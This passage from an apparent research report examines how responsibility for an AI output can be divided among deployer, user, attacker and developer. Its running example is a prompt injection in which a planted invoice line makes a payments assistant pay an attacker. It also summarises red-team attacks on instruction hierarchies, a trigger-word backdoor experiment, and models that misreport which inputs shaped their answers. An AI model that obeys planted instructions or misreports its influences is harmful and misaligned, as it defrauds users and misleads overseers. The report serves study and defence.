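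The remedy is to group text by the party that wrote it before assigning shares. The attacker's share is then 0.383 in all three rows. But this requires knowing who wrote each piece of text. If the two invoices arrived under different suppliers' names, the investigator may not know that they had the same author.

### Why transformers produce joint effects

Joint effects matter partly because the transformer's design makes them normal in language models. The transformer computes an attention score by multiplying a query from one token by a key from another. The words "pay my bills" can shape the query used to find a payee, and the planted line can supply a matching key, so this effect requires both.

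Repetition produces the opposite kind of joint effect. AttnTrace found that copies of a line split the attention between them. The output probability also cannot exceed 1, so once one invoice has raised it to 0.9, a second can add at most 0.1.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves more generally that transformers of the kind it analyses, however many layers they have, cannot represent a model whose output is the sum of separate contributions from each token. The proof for several layers uses sequences that repeat a single token. Attention takes a weighted average, which stays the same however many times the token is repeated, whereas a sum grows with each repetition.

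This result concerns a model's behaviour over all possible inputs. On a particular input, a sum of separate effects may be a close approximation, as it was when ContextCite explained an answer about Antarctica that depended on two sentences. An investigator therefore has to check for joint effects in each incident.

### Finding joint effects in long inputs

With three sources, the investigator can test all eight combinations. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, which is still practical for a short response. A document of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰, so the investigator has to skip nearly all of them.

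Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for joint effects with a Fourier transform, a technique that rewrites a function as a sum of simple patterns. Let f(S) be the model's score for its original response when only the sources in S remain. Then:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

The sum covers every group T of sources, and |S ∩ T| is the number of that group's members still in the input. Each group's term changes sign whenever the investigator removes or restores one member. The coefficient F(T) sets the size of the term, and a large coefficient for a group of two or more sources indicates a joint effect.

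The two planted invoices show how to read the coefficients:

| Case | Neither (constant) | First invoice | Second invoice | Both as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one enough | 0.675 | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Both necessary | 0.225 | −0.225 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

Each invoice's own coefficient is the same in both cases. The pair's coefficient is negative for an attack with a spare copy and positive for an attack in two parts. It would be zero if the invoices had independent effects that added up.

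SPEX relies on researchers' findings that, in language models, few coefficients are large and the large ones usually belong to small groups. The method hides sources in planned combinations, so that the unknown coefficients fall into a limited number of bins. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the pattern of hidden sources several times. With each shift, the coefficient in a bin either keeps its sign or flips, depending on which sources belong to its group. The resulting sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to read the sequence even when the small coefficients disturb it.

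Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of random deletions up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. For one question, people had already marked the three sentences, out of 128, that the answer depended on. SPEX ranked those three together as the most important three-way effect.

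Another test used a modified trolley problem, a moral puzzle about pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people. In this version, the trolley was already heading away from them, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular method of estimating Shapley values, gave the two appearances of the word "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a joint effect of both appearances with "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the original too closely, in which case the joint effect would be traceable to its training.

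For 100 sources and groups of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this about tenfold by using another pattern. When a group has a large coefficient, the groups made by dropping one of its members usually do too. In samples from two tasks, this held for more than 80% of those smaller groups.

ProxySPEX starts with random deletions, as ContextCite does, but fits a series of small decision trees to the results instead of a simple sum. A decision tree splits on one source and then on another within each branch, so it builds larger groups out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tests.

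Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of deletions about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the fitting procedure in ContextCite. LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of runs grew, which suggests that the remaining error came from joint effects that a simple sum cannot describe. ProxySPEX still needs far more runs than the 32 that ContextCite often uses. For an incident with a handful of identifiable sources, testing every combination takes fewer runs and measures the effects directly, so they don't have to be estimated.

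### Experiments with repeated context

Real inputs often repeat the same information, and attribution methods disagree about how to treat this repetition. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts for small open models, mainly GPT-2, while keeping the model's answer the same. They proposed a score called RISE, which measures how much information about the output a part of the input adds to what the other parts supply.

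The RISE paper motivates its method with a traveller who hears the same correct directions from two people. It argues that the first person should get the credit and the second almost none. But the paper also proves that under RISE two exact duplicates both score zero, since each supplies nothing that the other doesn't. With two planted invoices, RISE would therefore give both a score of zero, just as leave-one-out scoring does.

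The researchers measured how far each method split credit among repeated or overlapping parts, counting less splitting as better:

| Test | Attention | Removing parts of the input | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and paraphrased prompts | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping retrieved passages | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These figures don't support Sengupta and colleagues' conclusion that RISE suppresses repetition better than the older methods. Attention did best in the first test. In the second, RISE had the same average and spread as removing one part at a time. In a separate breakdown, RISE scored 0.06 to 0.10 for duplicated, paraphrased and reordered prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 0.50.

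The experiments do illustrate disagreement between methods. On one prompt, the removal method gave the user's question 92% of the credit, because the model could not produce the answer without it. A simplified version of RISE gave the question almost nothing and spread the credit over the system message and three passages. Choosing between these results requires deciding whether a source should get credit for being necessary or for adding information.

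### What the impossibility theorems prove

A stronger claim is that scores of this type can be useless even as a guide to a model's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a version of it for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
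- **Linearity.** If the inputs have separate effects that simply add up, each input's score is what it would be if the others did not exist.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that raising an applicant's income slightly would raise or lower a predicted risk. Call the first hypothesis the default. Specificity is the rate at which the person correctly keeps the default, and sensitivity is the rate at which they correctly reject it, each taken for the model on which they do worst. For every way of using the scores:

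specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which meets this limit. The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the real input and any chosen score. It does this by changing what the model does near the baseline, far from the real input, until the score comes out as required. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input and still have identical scores.

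The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain the constructed examples, as neural networks generally are. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't prove that the scores mislead for any particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to chance.

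The theorem doesn't apply directly to whole sources that an investigator either keeps or deletes, because such a source has only two values. But the shares still lose similar information. A second payments assistant, whose three sources have separate effects of 0.233, 0.283 and 0.383, would have the same Shapley values as the first. Deleting the planted line stops every false payment by the first assistant, but the second still makes one with a probability of about 0.52. Someone who knew only the shares could not tell whether the planted line was necessary. The theorem becomes more relevant when the question is how the assistant would have responded to slightly different wording, because the source can then take many values.

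*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when a developer retrains the model, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, which differs from the 2022 definition. The paper also misdescribes the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what methods with both fail to reveal.

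Caraker and colleagues' proof considers two closely correlated inputs. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first input, and another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking of the inputs that is faithful to each model has to reverse between them, so it isn't stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least some instability of this kind. The researchers recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties.

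This result concerns average importance across many retrained models, whereas an investigator usually has one fixed model and one incident. It is still a reason for caution about methods such as CausalArmor and AttnTrace, which use one model to explain the output of another, because two models that behave equally well may rely on different copies of the same information. The recommendation to report ties also still applies. If two invoices are identical and either was enough to produce the output, the evidence doesn't support ranking one above the other.

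### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the task first and then query the model directly. If an insurer wants to know whether a confirmation step would have prevented the loss, the investigator can add the step, run the assistant many times and report how often it still pays. The insurer doesn't need the deployer's Shapley value to answer that question.

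When several sources acted together, the investigator can report their joint effect without dividing it. In the payments case, the investigator would report that the planted line and the user's request together produced a false payment 30% of the time, and that the deployer's instruction raised this to 90%. This is less convenient than a percentage for each party, but anyone with access to the model can check it.

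A joint effect still depends on the scale, as the change from 0.4 to −4.2 showed. It also depends on how the investigator treats links between sources. The assistant fetched the invoice only because the user asked it to pay bills. If the investigator deletes the request but leaves the invoice in the input, the false payment still occurs 20% of the time, and the user's leave-one-out score is 0.7. If the investigator instead restarts the run without the request, the assistant never opens the invoice, and the score rises to 0.9.

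### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that allows one outcome to have several causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use an early version with three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, there must be some change to the other circumstances that would make the outcome depend on the cause, without preventing the outcome while the cause is present. Third, the cause must contain no unnecessary parts.

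Each of the two planted invoices is a cause by this definition. The assistant would have paid without the first invoice, but if the second had been missing, the payment would have depended on the first. The same reasoning applies to the second.

Chockler and Halpern then measure how close each cause came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. Because they don't have to add up to a fixed total, one party's degree does not reduce another's.

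This measure can also use facts that a test of presence and absence ignores. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model of the event records only who threw, both throws are causes. If it also records whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause, with a degree of 1/2. Similarly, if the assistant's log shows that it paid the false payee after reading the first invoice and before opening the second, the first invoice is the only cause, although removing either one alone would not have stopped the payment.

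The original payments case raises a further problem, because it involves chance. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, recommends treating the rules of a situation as fixed and putting the uncertainty into background conditions. Suppose each run of the assistant draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the false payment if the number is below the probability in the first table. A payment with all three sources present then falls into one of three cases:

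| Random number | Share of false payments | Deployer | User | Planted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 22% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 11% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From 0.3 to 0.9 | 67% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the lowest range, the planted line works with either the deployer's instruction or the user's request, so the payment would still happen if one of those two were removed. In the highest range, all three are necessary. The average degrees are 0.78 for the deployer, 0.89 for the user and 1 for the planted line. An investigator who recorded only that the payment happened cannot tell which row applies. The table also assumes that the same random number would have decided the outcome under every combination, which is another choice about how to model the assistant.

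Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a party knew or should have known. They imagine ten marksmen shooting at a prisoner when only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, the deployer's blame depends on how likely a planted invoice should have seemed when the company turned off confirmation.

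The definition of a cause is a choice. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern lets an investigator hold other circumstances fixed only at their actual values. Neither invoice is then a cause by itself, because the other was actually present. The pair is the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to prove one definition right and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

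The result also depends on how one models the situation. In Halpern's earlier paper, a forest burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match. Either alone would have started the fire if the wood was dry, but both were necessary if it was wet. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it focuses the argument on how the world works. With a language model, people can often settle that argument by removing one input, keeping the other, and running the model again.

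Multiple causes are common even in simple systems. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the 2015 definition to calculate every actual cause of predictions by small neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. It found more than one cause in 68.7% of cases. In a case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the typical number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were false. The method handled up to 28 variables, so it might suit an incident that an investigator has reduced to a few sources and events, but not a document divided into words.

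### Questions with a definite answer

A question about the payment has a definite answer if it specifies what to change, what replaces any removed material, and which outcome to measure. The planted line was necessary, because the false payment never occurred without it. Deleting the deployer's instruction would have cut the probability of the false payment from 0.9 to 0.3. People who prefer different rules for dividing credit can all accept these statements.

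Rankings are less secure because they can change with the choice of baseline. Leave-one-out scoring, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all put the planted line first, the user second and the deployer third, but the deployer overtook the user when the deployer's baseline was an instruction to ask for confirmation. An investigator who reports a ranking should therefore repeat the calculation with every baseline the parties might reasonably defend.

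Each source's percentage share of an output is undefined until someone chooses the scale, the baseline, the boundaries between sources and the rule for dividing the total. A contract could fix all four before anything goes wrong, and the arithmetic would then give one result. The parties could argue about whether the contract was fair, but no experiment on the model could show that the resulting percentages were the true ones. The percentages would also leave out the developer, because the same trained model was present in every combination of sources.

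## How much of an output belongs to the model itself

The developer's share is the hardest to measure, because deleting the trained weights would leave no model to run. Replacing them with random numbers would make the model output gibberish, so training would count as necessary for every sentence the original model wrote, harmful or not.

The investigator therefore has to compare the model with some substitute, and each substitute answers a different question:

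| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the model and remove the supplied material | Could the model have produced this from what it learned in training? |
| Give the same input to another company's model | Would a different product have done the same? |
| Give the same input to an earlier version of the model | Did later training introduce the behaviour? |
| Train the model again on different data | Would it have happened if the developer had chosen differently? |

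In the payments case, the first comparison helps show where the payee's name came from. The model could hardly have learned the attacker's chosen name in training, so it came from the input. The model's tendency to act on a line in a document came from training, and this comparison doesn't measure that tendency.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variation in a large set of creative answers among its causes. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation in originality and the prompt explained 36%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 51% and 4%. These percentages describe differences across many answers, so they can't be read as the model's and the prompt's shares of one answer. If every company's model had paid the false payee, the choice of model would explain none of the variation, even though each payment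 depended on the model's training.

Model diffing compares a model with an earlier version of itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both versions on the same texts and lists the tokens that the later version favours more strongly. Such comparisons can miss the most important change. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. But when a Gemma model was fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman, both methods missed the assumption and instead reported a real side effect of the fine-tuning, which was that answers became shorter and less detailed. Model diffing also cannot identify what the developer contributed before the earlier version existed.

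### A test with passages of known origin

The first comparison, with the supplied material removed, seems the easiest to interpret. According to *ContextCite*, an attribution method should give the documents no credit if the model uses knowledge from its training instead. Researchers call knowledge from training in-weight knowledge and knowledge from the documents in-context knowledge. The comparison is harder to interpret when the same fact is in both the model's weights and the documents.

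Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deliberately created overlap between what a model had learned in training and what it was given in context. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and kept the base versions for comparison. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages. Three passages come from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection left out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o picked relevant passages and merged the shuffled set into one document that read smoothly, while the researchers kept track of each passage's origin. When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

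The researchers then tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which estimates Shapley values from the model's internal vectors. They first checked whether the k highest-scoring passages mattered to the base model:

sufficiency = (A_top − A_none) / (A_all − A_none)

necessity = (A_all − A_rest) / (A_all − A_none)

A is the base model's accuracy when it is given only the top k passages, no passages, all six passages, or the passages that remain after the top k are removed. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages and 80% with all six. If accuracy is 70% with only the top passage, that passage's sufficiency is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75. If accuracy is 60% without it, its necessity is (80 − 60)/(80 − 40), or 0.5. The combined score is the square root of their product, about 0.61.

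Next, the researchers compared each method's ranking of the passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned model, using a measure called rank-biased overlap:

agreement = (1 − ρ) Σ_d ρ^(d−1) O_d

O_d is the proportion of the top d passages that the two rankings share. With ρ at 0.5, agreement about first place carries half the weight, agreement about the top two carries a quarter, and so on. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on average. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the combined score and the agreement, so a method must do well on both to get a high overall score.

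The table gives the results for the top three passages.

| Model and method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Agreement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ContextCite | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, AttriBoT | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B, TracLLM | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
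| Qwen3-8B, ContextCite | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
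| Qwen3-32B, TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

TracLLM was usually best at finding passages that mattered to the base model, but its rankings were among the least stable. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone gave the full benefit of the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that benefit, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information. Agreement between rankings was low throughout, and the lowest figures were barely above chance.

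Small differences in the table mean little. The study gives no error margins, and nearly all the Llama results for sufficiency and necessity, apart from TokenShapley's, are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests they are based on very few questions.

The last test measured whether the scores could reveal a passage's origin. It used only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the base model, answered correctly without any passages. The researchers converted each method's scores into labels, generally treating high scores as in-context knowledge and low scores as in-weight knowledge. Guessing would get half the labels right, and every result was close to that. The best was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. On the two smaller models, no other cutoff between high and low scores would have helped.

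The test's design partly explains this result. The fine-tuned model could already answer these questions unaided, so removing a passage from either collection might change very little, and an influence score can't identify the origin of a passage that had no influence. The methods may still be measuring influence correctly, but the test shows that an investigator can't use their scores to work out what the model learned in training.

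### Two meanings of a low score

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a document stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned this in training, it will give the same answer without the document, so the document gets a low score. An irrelevant document also gets a low score, so someone who discards low-scoring documents as irrelevant could throw away the evidence needed to check the answer.

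Whether the first low score is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues want a method to credit the knowledge in a passage, so they expect the passage's ranking to stay the same after fine-tuning. On the removal view, the ranking should change, because the passage has less effect once the weights can supply the same fact. The output is then overdetermined, with the model's training as one of the sufficient causes. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, as expected on the removal view.

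An investigator can partly resolve the ambiguity by asking the question again without the documents. If the model gives the same answer, its training was enough to produce it. If the answer changes and every passage has a low score, several passages probably contain the original answer. Neither result shows whether the model used its training or the documents in the original run, when both were available.

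A model's internal vectors may contain information about whether an answer came from its memory or from the text it was given. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples in which only one of these sources was available. They removed a name from a passage if the model could recall it from memory, and left it in if the model couldn't. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors then distinguished the two cases with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers that used only the text scored about 0.65, so the wording explained only part of the result.

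The classifier did worse, at 0.72, when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage. When memory and the passage were each sufficient, it labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Investigators most need to settle this case, but nobody has a correct label to check against. The method needs a new classifier for each model and works best on factual questions with a short, identifiable answer.

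Asking the model what influenced its answer is less reliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of eleven frontier models rarely acknowledged supplied information that had influenced their answers, and that the others credited information that had played no part.

### When a request releases what training supplied

Suppose a user asks for dangerous technical instructions in one sentence and the model provides them. The request triggered the answer, but the technical content came from the model's training. A removal test would still attribute the answer entirely to the request, because the model would not have given it without being asked.

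O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, show how to separate what a model learned in training from what its prompt supplies. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge. When tested on threat-related facts without being shown the answer options, they scored at about chance. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it.

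A model trained without certain data can help show how much the developer's decision to include that data contributed to an output. If this filtered model cannot answer a one-sentence request that the original model answered, training supplied the content of the original answer. If the user instead pasted in a technical paper and asked for a summary, the filtered model might produce much the same text, which would indicate that the content came from the prompt. In that case, the developer contributed the model's ability to read the paper and its tendency to help.

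A model's knowledge and its willingness to share it need separate tests, because a model may have learned dangerous facts but refuse to state them until a user finds wording that gets past the refusal. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge in models without formal training as assistants, so their results bear only on knowledge.

### Where a harmful request takes effect

Another approach looks for the parts of the model through which a harmful request changes the output. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use causal mediation analysis, which replaces one internal part's values and measures how far the output moves. They ran pairs of prompts such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. During the harmful run, they replaced the values in one part M with those from the harmless run, then calculated:

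effect(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P*_harmful(M) − P_harmless|

P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the asterisk marks the run with replaced values. The distance between two sets is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. If the distance is 1.2 before the replacement and 0.9 after it, M has an effect of 0.3.

Across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the largest positive effects came from late layers, though the final layer's effect was negative. Within the late layers, the effect came mainly from the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Most attention blocks had almost no effect. The final quarter of the prompt's tokens mattered much more than the rest. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful output results mainly from failures in late MLP blocks.

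The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The experiments measure the next token, not a complete harmful answer. In the case study of the bomb and the book, replacing the values in layer 22 changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word begins a refusal or a set of instructions. The prompts in each pair differ in subject as well as harmfulness. The changed words also often come near the end of the prompt. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so its design alone would favour late tokens in late layers.

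The layer results are also hard to reconcile with the described method. Everything after a given layer depends only on that layer's output, so replacing all of that output with values from the harmless run should reproduce the harmless result exactly and give every layer the maximum effect. The reported effects near or below zero suggest that the experiment replaced something else.

Even a flawless version of this method would not measure the developer's share. The prompt can affect the output only by passing through the trained weights, so finding its route doesn't show how to divide credit between the prompt and the weights. Knowing the route could help a developer decide where to intervene. When Ganguli and Moraffah adjusted the three layers with the largest effects, the model's defence against harmful prompts improved by about 4%.

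### What it would take to measure the developer's share

The developer's contribution becomes measurable once the investigator names a decision that the developer could have made differently. The calculation then resembles a leave-one-out score:

effect of the decision = p(output | same input, actual training) − p(output | same input, alternative training)

For the payments assistant, the alternative might be training the model to question a changed payee. The comparison would then measure the effect of omitting that training, and the result would depend on which alternative was chosen.

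In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option.

| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% |
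| Ordinary, plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% |

Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The effects also changed with later training. After all the models had gone through the same assistant training, the one trained on extra material about bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. An investigator therefore can't measure the effect of each training stage separately and add up the results.

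One retrained model may not be enough, because training involves chance. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to teach a small model to respond to a nonsense word with a secret code. Three training runs with identical settings produced the code in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses. Tice and colleagues' error margins cover changes in question wording, not differences between training runs.

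Training data is also very repetitive. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to other questions became harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on only a random 5% was enough to produce roughly the full effect. Removing the 20% that an attribution method ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%. The examples together caused the behaviour, but almost any one of them could have been removed without much effect.

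Methods that estimate the influence of training documents without retraining work poorly when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50.

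Part of the problem is that the usual calculation multiplies a token's signal by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model predicts a fact with 99% confidence, only a hundredth of the signal remains. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the proportion of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset. The tests looked for the sources of facts that a 4-billion-parameter model had learned in fine-tuning, which is much easier than searching the full training data of a frontier model.

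For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data, the earlier versions and enough computing power to run these comparisons. The developer, whose own share is in dispute, would therefore have to run them or give someone else access.

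## What models do when instructions from different sources conflict

An investigator who can't retrain a model can still give it two conflicting instructions and see which one it follows. Suppose the system message specifies camelCase for data fields and the user asks for snake_case. If the reply uses snake_case, the model followed the user's instruction.

This result is easier to interpret than an influence score. A source can get a high score just for supplying necessary facts, whereas in a conflict experiment both instructions stay in the input and concern the same choice. Anyone who reads the reply can tell which instruction the model followed, even if the model is closed.

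The experiment needs controls because a model may follow an instruction for reasons unrelated to its source. It may prefer snake_case no matter who asks for it, for example, so researchers swap the instructions between the sources and average the results. They also test each instruction on its own. Laddha and colleagues ran this check on open models and found that most were less likely to follow a lone instruction when a tool returned it than when a user typed it, by up to 25 percentage points. Some of the user's advantage over tool results therefore did not come from the conflict.

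When the sources agree, conflict experiments can't show which one mattered. If the deployer and the user both want a formal tone, the model may write the same reply whichever one it follows. In the payments case, all the sources favoured a payment, so a conflict experiment couldn't show how much each contributed. It could test only a narrower question, such as which payee the model pays when the user names one and the invoice names another.

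### System messages against user messages

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules. In one prompt, the system message required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. For each task and pair, each rule appeared once in the system message, which made 1,200 prompts. A program checked the replies.

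The six models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time. When rules conflicted, they obeyed the system message far less often, with averages ranging from 10% for Qwen2.5-7B to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. All six also favored lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer, regardless of which source gave the rule. If a model writes in lowercase despite a system message requiring capitals, its training may explain the result better than anything about the user's message.

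Clear wording helped more than the system role did. In one test, the researchers labelled the two rules as constraints 1 and 2 and told the model in the system message which to follow. GPT-4o obeyed the intended rule 71% of the time, compared with 37% when the same guidance had no labels. With labels, all six models obeyed more often when the guidance was in the user's message instead.

In a later version of *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether social cues could get models to favor the higher-ranked instruction, which the system role had not done. They put two conflicting rules in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of experts. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranked source, as a percentage of replies that followed exactly one rule.

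| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social cue did better than the system role, but not every cue helped in every model. The researchers balanced the order of the rules and the assignment of the cues, so a cue with no effect would score 50%. All three models followed the majority's rule more than half the time. Attributing a rule to a CEO hardly helped in Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO.

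The comparison with the system role is also uneven because the system's rule always came first, in a separate message from the task, while the user's rule came last, next to the task. The low scores in the first column could be due to the system role, the early position or the distance from the task.

### How training changes the winner

Developers can train a model to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, using simple rules that a program could check, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. During training, a second model wrote, tested and revised lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

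The gain depended on which sources conflicted. In OpenAI's own test conversations, the share rose from 83% to 95% when the deployer's instructions conflicted with the user's, but stayed at 86% when the system message conflicted with the deployer's instructions.

A model could do well on many of these tests by refusing everything, so a refusal doesn't prove that it understood whose instruction applied. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that is not confidential according to the system message. Leaving these requests out of training lowered the average score on harmless requests from 95% to 83%.

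The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. Attackers got the original model to break its rules in 36% of their assigned tasks and the retrained model in 12%, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that Guo and colleagues' training data included conflicts over how to do a task, or whether a rule permits it, but none between two complete tasks. Chen and colleagues built 9,544 examples in which two messages each contain an instruction to process the other. In one, the system message is an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap capitals and lowercase in the system message. The correct reply wraps the user's message in tags without following it.

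They measured the effect with a ratio:

conflict resistance = performance with the conflict / performance without it

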